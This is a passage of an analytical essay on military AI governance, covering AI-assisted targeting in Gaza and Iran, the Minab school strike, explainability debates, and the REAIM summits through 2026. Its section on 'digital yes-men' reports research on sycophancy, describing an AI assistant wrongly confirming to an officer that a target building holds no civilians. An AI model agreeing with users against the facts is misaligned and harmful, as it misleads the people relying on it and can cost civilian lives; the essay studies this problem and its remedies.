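Davison told the panel that armed forces were already using decision-support systems. The war in Gaza, which began eight months later, brought these systems much more attention. According to press reports, Israel used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to identify buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender to identify people. GRIP, a Belgian peace-research group, found in *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) that the Gospel generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts had identified about 50 a year. The study also discusses a Palestinian communication to the UN that distinguished meaningful human control from "nominal human input", a phrase that describes much the same danger as Davison's rubber stamp.

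The Israeli military denied using AI to select bombing targets and dismissed the reports as exaggerations, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). In *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Articles of War, 2024), Klonowska quoted Israeli experts who said the two systems were used at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target. If they are right, much depends on how carefully people later checked the systems' suggestions, and the number of targets does not show this. GRIP cautions that the destruction might have been the same without AI.

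The United States used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. It therefore did both kinds of work that Pavlin had distinguished. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that, with Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This averages one every 86 seconds, although planners may have prepared many of them earlier.

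Older figures give some reason to doubt Maven's reliability. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, which showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The version in use two years later may have been better.

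On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human mistake in war. A preliminary Pentagon investigation pointed to outdated targeting data (The Washington Post, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had missed an analyst's note about the site and that its computer systems did not exchange information.

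By September, AI had a larger part in the explanation. Erfan recounts a Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed over-reliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That would not rule out over-reliance on AI, since a human is supposed to make the final decision whenever a force uses decision support.

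Both explanations may be partly right. Old data about the school could have misled a human analyst too, and a fast targeting process leaves less time to discover that the data are old. Davison's advice to cross-check the machine's output would have been sensible either way. But the Pentagon had still not published its review in October, so Minab was not firm evidence that decision-support software had caused the strike.

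Davison had also called for information on how armed forces use these systems and what harm results. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, reports that in March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without records of which strikes used AI, no one can reliably compare the civilian harm from those strikes with that from strikes that did not.

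## The Seoul panel on explainability and the summits' later course, 2024 to 2026

On 28 November 2023, nine months after the first summit, DILEMA held a public roundtable in The Hague on how governments could regulate military AI. The Asser Institute's invitation, *International governance of military AI* (2023), called the UN talks on autonomous weapons useful but relatively slow. The organisers wanted to take stock of newer initiatives such as REAIM and to ask how far existing law could already guide the development and purchase of military AI, before anyone was harmed.

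Daan Kayser of PAX, one of DILEMA's partners, was to speak about the talks on autonomous weapons and the rules that might result. Boutin was to discuss states' duty to respect international law, and to ensure that others respect it, when they design, develop and adopt military AI. Machiko Kanetake of Utrecht University, who became the Asser Institute's academic director in 2025, was to discuss due diligence and liability in the defence industry. For companies, the Call to Action had contained only a request to promote responsible use.

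### The session in Seoul

The team chose a narrower subject for the second summit. Its session on 9 September 2024 was titled "Beyond the Black Box: Unpacking Explainability in Military AI". A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal process they cannot follow.

Bo moderated the panel. According to the Asser Institute's *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (2024), the speakers were Woodcock, the engineering lecturer Zena Assaad, the philosopher Nathan Wood and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Hong, a lawyer at the headquarters of the US Eighth Army in South Korea. Boutin was not among them. Unlike the panel in The Hague, this one included a serving officer.

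The institute advertised a live stream, but there is no known public recording of the session, or a written report like Woodcock's on the Hague panel. The speakers' positions therefore have to come from their published work. According to the announcement, the panel was to discuss whether military operations, law or ethics require explainability, how to achieve enough of it from design to use, and the implications for governance.

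In a preview of the session, the Asser Institute (2024) defined explainability as the ability to describe a system's internal mechanisms in terms humans can understand. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats it as one part of transparency, alongside predictability and reliability. A program can have one of these qualities without another. For example, a user may be able to predict a program's output without knowing the reasons for it, or may receive a clear explanation of one output but be unable to predict the next.

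Different people also need different explanations. The designer of a program that identifies ammunition lorries has months and thousands of images to work with. If the program turns out to respond to the depot gate in the background, the designer can retrain it. An officer with one image and half a minute needs to know whether to believe this identification. One line might be enough, such as "The lorry left a known depot an hour ago, but dust hides its markings." If the lorry turns out to have carried flour, an investigator has weeks to find out which version of the program was running, what data it had, what it displayed and what the officer did next. Good records would answer most of those questions, even if nobody could explain the program's calculations.

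### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argued that armed forces may expect too much from explanations. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, and the people who fire it need to predict when it will work, which they can do without explanations. Wood also considered some opaque AI, such as software that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight, unlikely to pick the wrong target.

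Opaque systems used in riskier settings are a harder case. If a weapon acts without supervision, nobody reads its explanations as it acts. A list drawn up beforehand of everything that might affect its choices would be too long to use or incomplete, because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter. If a person supervises the system, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused a mistake, while a full one takes time the person may not have and perhaps requires a computer scientist's training.

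Explanations can also look convincing when they are worthless. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition program assessed a photograph of a dog. The heat map showing which parts of the picture counted as evidence for a Siberian husky was very similar to the one showing the evidence for a transverse flute.

Wood worries most that commanders might hand a system that can explain itself to people who barely know it, assuming that anyone can read its explanations, or might treat explainability as a "check box" to tick before deployment. Wood would prefer each system to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it, as each military dog has. A dog's handler cannot see into its mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave, and will usually predict this better than an animal psychologist who can explain dogs in general. Wood distinguishes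 six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger.

The article's main historical example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to failures of teamwork and communication, and to overconfidence in the ship's combat system. In Wood's account, a better understanding of the system's internal processes would not have prevented the disaster.

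The comparison with dogs works less well for decision-support software. A handler works with one dog for years and usually sees at once when it does something wrong. A targeting program may have hundreds of users, change with every update and make mistakes that nobody discovers for months. Its users may also have more time, since an officer planning tomorrow's strike may have hours to read an explanation. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if this means missing some real targets. A force that wants as many targets as possible might instead accept more false alarms.

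### The legal case for explanations

Humanitarian law does not mention explainability, so the legal case for it is indirect. It builds on Woodcock's argument, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Annual report 2024*, that opaque software can distort an officer's legal decisions. If the program shows the officer that it marked a lorry because of the depot the lorry came from, instead of only drawing a red box around the lorry, a colleague can check whether that depot still holds ammunition.

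Explanations could also help with legal review. Wood cites a 2023 article by McFarland and Assaad, who found that weapons that continue to learn while in use need a much more stringent review but are not automatically unlawful. A reviewer who knows why such a weapon has changed its behaviour can presumably better judge whether it needs another review.

After an unlawful attack, prosecutors have to establish what the accused knew and intended. According to the Asser Institute (2026), Bo said this could be difficult in cases involving Maven, because an officer may have trusted the software too much or made an honest mistake of fact. Bo has also argued that programmers of autonomous weapons can be criminally responsible if they could have foreseen the risks. Records of what a program displayed, and why, would help a court in both kinds of case.

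Wood agrees that explanations help designers and troubleshooters, so the dispute is mainly about the officer who has to decide whether to attack. The law requires that officer to have good enough grounds for treating the target as lawful, but not to understand a neural network. A long record of successful tests provides some grounds, but little information about a particular target, such as a lorry on the screen. A brief explanation may help the officer assess that target, provided that it is accurate and the officer has been trained to question it.

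### The Blueprint for Action

On 10 September, the day after the panel, governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), records 61 supporting states and more than 90 represented at the ministerial meeting. China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not support the Blueprint.

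Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) called it disappointing that roughly 30 governments had not endorsed principles that already reflected the "lowest common denominator". It did not take this as a sign of indifference, noting that Chinese representatives in one session had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

The REAIM (2024) text is nevertheless closer to DILEMA's 2023 requests than the Call was. It names humanitarian law and human rights law, and it lists decision support for combat operations among the "high impact applications" that deserve particular attention from policymakers. It also encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures, which the Call did not mention.

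The wording on legal review leaves unclear whether such review covers targeting software, the gap that DILEMA had wanted to close. The passage on human judgement calls for "appropriate" human involvement and "appropriate" measures, but leaves each government to decide what that means.

On explainability, the Blueprint states that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what AI systems produce. "Relevant personnel" could mean the designer, the officer or the investigator, who need different things. The sentence also pairs trust with explanation, the combination that worried Wood. The panel is unlikely to have affected this wording, since it met only the day before governments endorsed the text.

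Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint an "incremental step forward" and warned that going too fast might deter many countries. Alexi Drew, an adviser at the ICRC, was less patient, pointing out that companies were selling such systems just outside the doors. Korean companies exhibited in the lobby of a Seoul hotel throughout the summit.

### After DILEMA: Kwik and the digital yes-men

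The institute's work on military AI continued after DILEMA ended in December 2024. The Asser Institute's *Annual report 2025* mentions a July 2025 workshop on where research should go next, and a study of bias that Bo wrote with Laura Bruun for SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm. Kwik was by then attached to ELSA Lab Defence, according to the Asser Institute's *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, and had joined the team drafting a manual on the international law of AI in warfare.

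In 2025 Kwik published an article on sycophancy, the tendency of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to agree with their users. The Dutch army has been developing its own version, DefGPT, to help operators in wartime. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* gives the example of an officer who hopes a military objective is clear of civilians. The AI assistant confirms that it is, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

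Kwik traces the problem to training. Models learn from human language, which tends to affirm and avoid confrontation. People who rate a model's answers also prefer those that match their own beliefs, so further training on the ratings rewards agreement. In Stories of Purpose The Hague's *AI in the battlefield*, Kwik said this is a systematic problem, not "an occasional fluke".

Some of the proposed remedies are technical. Developers can train a model on exchanges in which someone corrects a false assumption, and penalise it for agreeing when the user is wrong. Armed forces can also adapt their procedures and teach officers to avoid language that invites agreement. For example, "Who is in the building?" is a safer question than "The building is empty now, isn't it?"

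Both remedies have limits. Trainers must know the right answer to penalise a wrong one, and in war they may learn it only after the attack. Careful phrasing requires people to remember their training when they are tired. Sycophancy is also a problem for supporters of explainability, because a language model that wrongly agrees with an officer can usually give plausible reasons for agreeing.

### The Global Commission

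Meanwhile, the Global Commission, a much larger group, was working on military AI with a mandate from the Dutch government. The Foreign Ministry had launched it at the 2023 summit and asked The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) to act as its secretariat. HCSS had also been a partner in DILEMA.

*Responsible by Design* (2025), GC REAIM's final report, lists 17 commissioners, 31 expert advisers and a chair, the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. It does not list Boutin, Bo, Woodcock or Kwik, or thank them for comments. DILEMA had looser connections to the Commission. Assaad and Jessica Dorsey were two of the three advisers who reviewed the text throughout the drafting, and Dorsey had organised an online symposium on decision support with Bo in 2024. The Asser Institute also lists a DILEMA lecture by Tim Sweijs, the Commission's scientific adviser.

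The foreign and defence ministries of the three summit hosts, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, commented on the Commission's work before publication.

The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and armed forces should maintain it for as long as they use the system. This is close to DILEMA's approach and to its full name. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), one of the report's three guiding principles is that people who develop and use military AI should be able to exercise "informed human agency".

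The Commission also made five core recommendations. It said that military AI should be based on ethical principles and international law, and that national policies should guarantee human responsibility. It also called for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help countries build capacity. The Commission ended its work when it published the report in September 2025, five months before governments met to consider how to respond to it.

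### A Coruña and the Pathways to Action

The third summit, originally planned for the second half of 2025, took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. The programme from REAIM (2026) lists no session under DILEMA's name, unsurprisingly, since the project had ended 13 months earlier. It lists Kwik on two panels, one on a toolkit for sustaining human agency in military AI and another, moderated by Wood, on cognitive warfare and neurotechnology. Assaad spoke in the opening plenary. A roundtable on explainability and traceability had no speaker from the Asser Institute.

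The outcome document, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), is addressed to states, companies, researchers and others, and contains more practical measures than its predecessors. The table compares it with the Blueprint and with what DILEMA published in 2023.

| Subject | DILEMA, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A priority for talks on regulation | Deserves "particular policy attention" | Should "support, not replace" human judgement |
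| Human judgement | No delegation of decisions that require it | "Appropriate human involvement" | Involvement that takes account of context, function, training and fatigue |
| Legal review | Article 36 review of AI used in targeting | "Effective legal review procedures" | Reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Explainability | A challenge, in Woodcock's panel report | Staff able to understand and explain outputs | Risk assessments, audit trails and documentation |
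| People as targets | Precise criteria set by humans | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The language on legal review now resembles Article 36, but it applies only as far as each state's existing obligations and national procedures do. A government that does not consider targeting software a means of warfare therefore has no new reason to review it.

The change on explainability is more useful. The Blueprint described what staff should be able to do, whereas Pathways to Action recommends records, incident reports and investigations after operations. These would especially help the investigator, and would also show which airstrikes had used AI, something the American military could not say a month later. But the United States did not endorse Pathways to Action.

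Governments retreated on nuclear weapons. The Blueprint had called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over decisions to use them, but Pathways to Action does not mention the subject. RSIS was not surprised by this omission, since every nuclear-armed state had either opposed a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks or abstained. Pathways to Action also omits the Commission's proposals for a permanent forum and an expert network, though it takes note of the Commission's report by name. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) presents this mention as proof of a "direct contribution" to policy, although governments left out three of the five core recommendations.

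Support was smaller than in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 names. China is again absent from the list, and this was the first outcome document that the United States did not endorse.

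*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. *Artificial Urgency* (Just Security, 2026) links the missing endorsements to the more prescriptive text, but acknowledges that no state had officially explained its decision. Both the tension and the text may have mattered. A government has more to consider before accepting audit trails than before accepting "appropriate human involvement".

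The same article criticises a proposal from the opening plenary to shorten military procurement so that armed forces can keep up with AI. Procurement is slow partly because this is when engineers verify that a system is safe and fit for use. Shortening it would leave less time for the testing that Pathways to Action recommends.

When the third summit ended, it was unclear whether there would be a fourth. Pathways to Action refers to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but neither RSIS nor Just Security could name one. In the RSIS commentary, Harjani and Mei Ching Liu argue that middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea could keep the series going without the United States or China. They think another summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice, since three outcome documents already exist.

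### The General Assembly takes up military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. For that reason, RSIS rejects the suggestion that the UN process drew support away from REAIM. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes the UN process as more formal than REAIM and more inclusive of states.

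The 2025 resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Bo and Woodcock took part. Bo welcomed the attention to decision-support systems as broadening the debate beyond autonomous weapons, a change DILEMA had requested three years earlier.

The two researchers afterwards listed matters they want states to take up, including which extra precautions humanitarian law requires when an officer relies on decision-support software. They also want states to share experience as they develop legal reviews for such software, and to clarify the responsibility of companies that are increasingly involved in targeting. The list also includes software that analyses threats before a war begins, because its errors could affect whether a state uses force. The Geneva meeting was a discussion, not a negotiation, and states have yet to answer most of the questions on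 the list.
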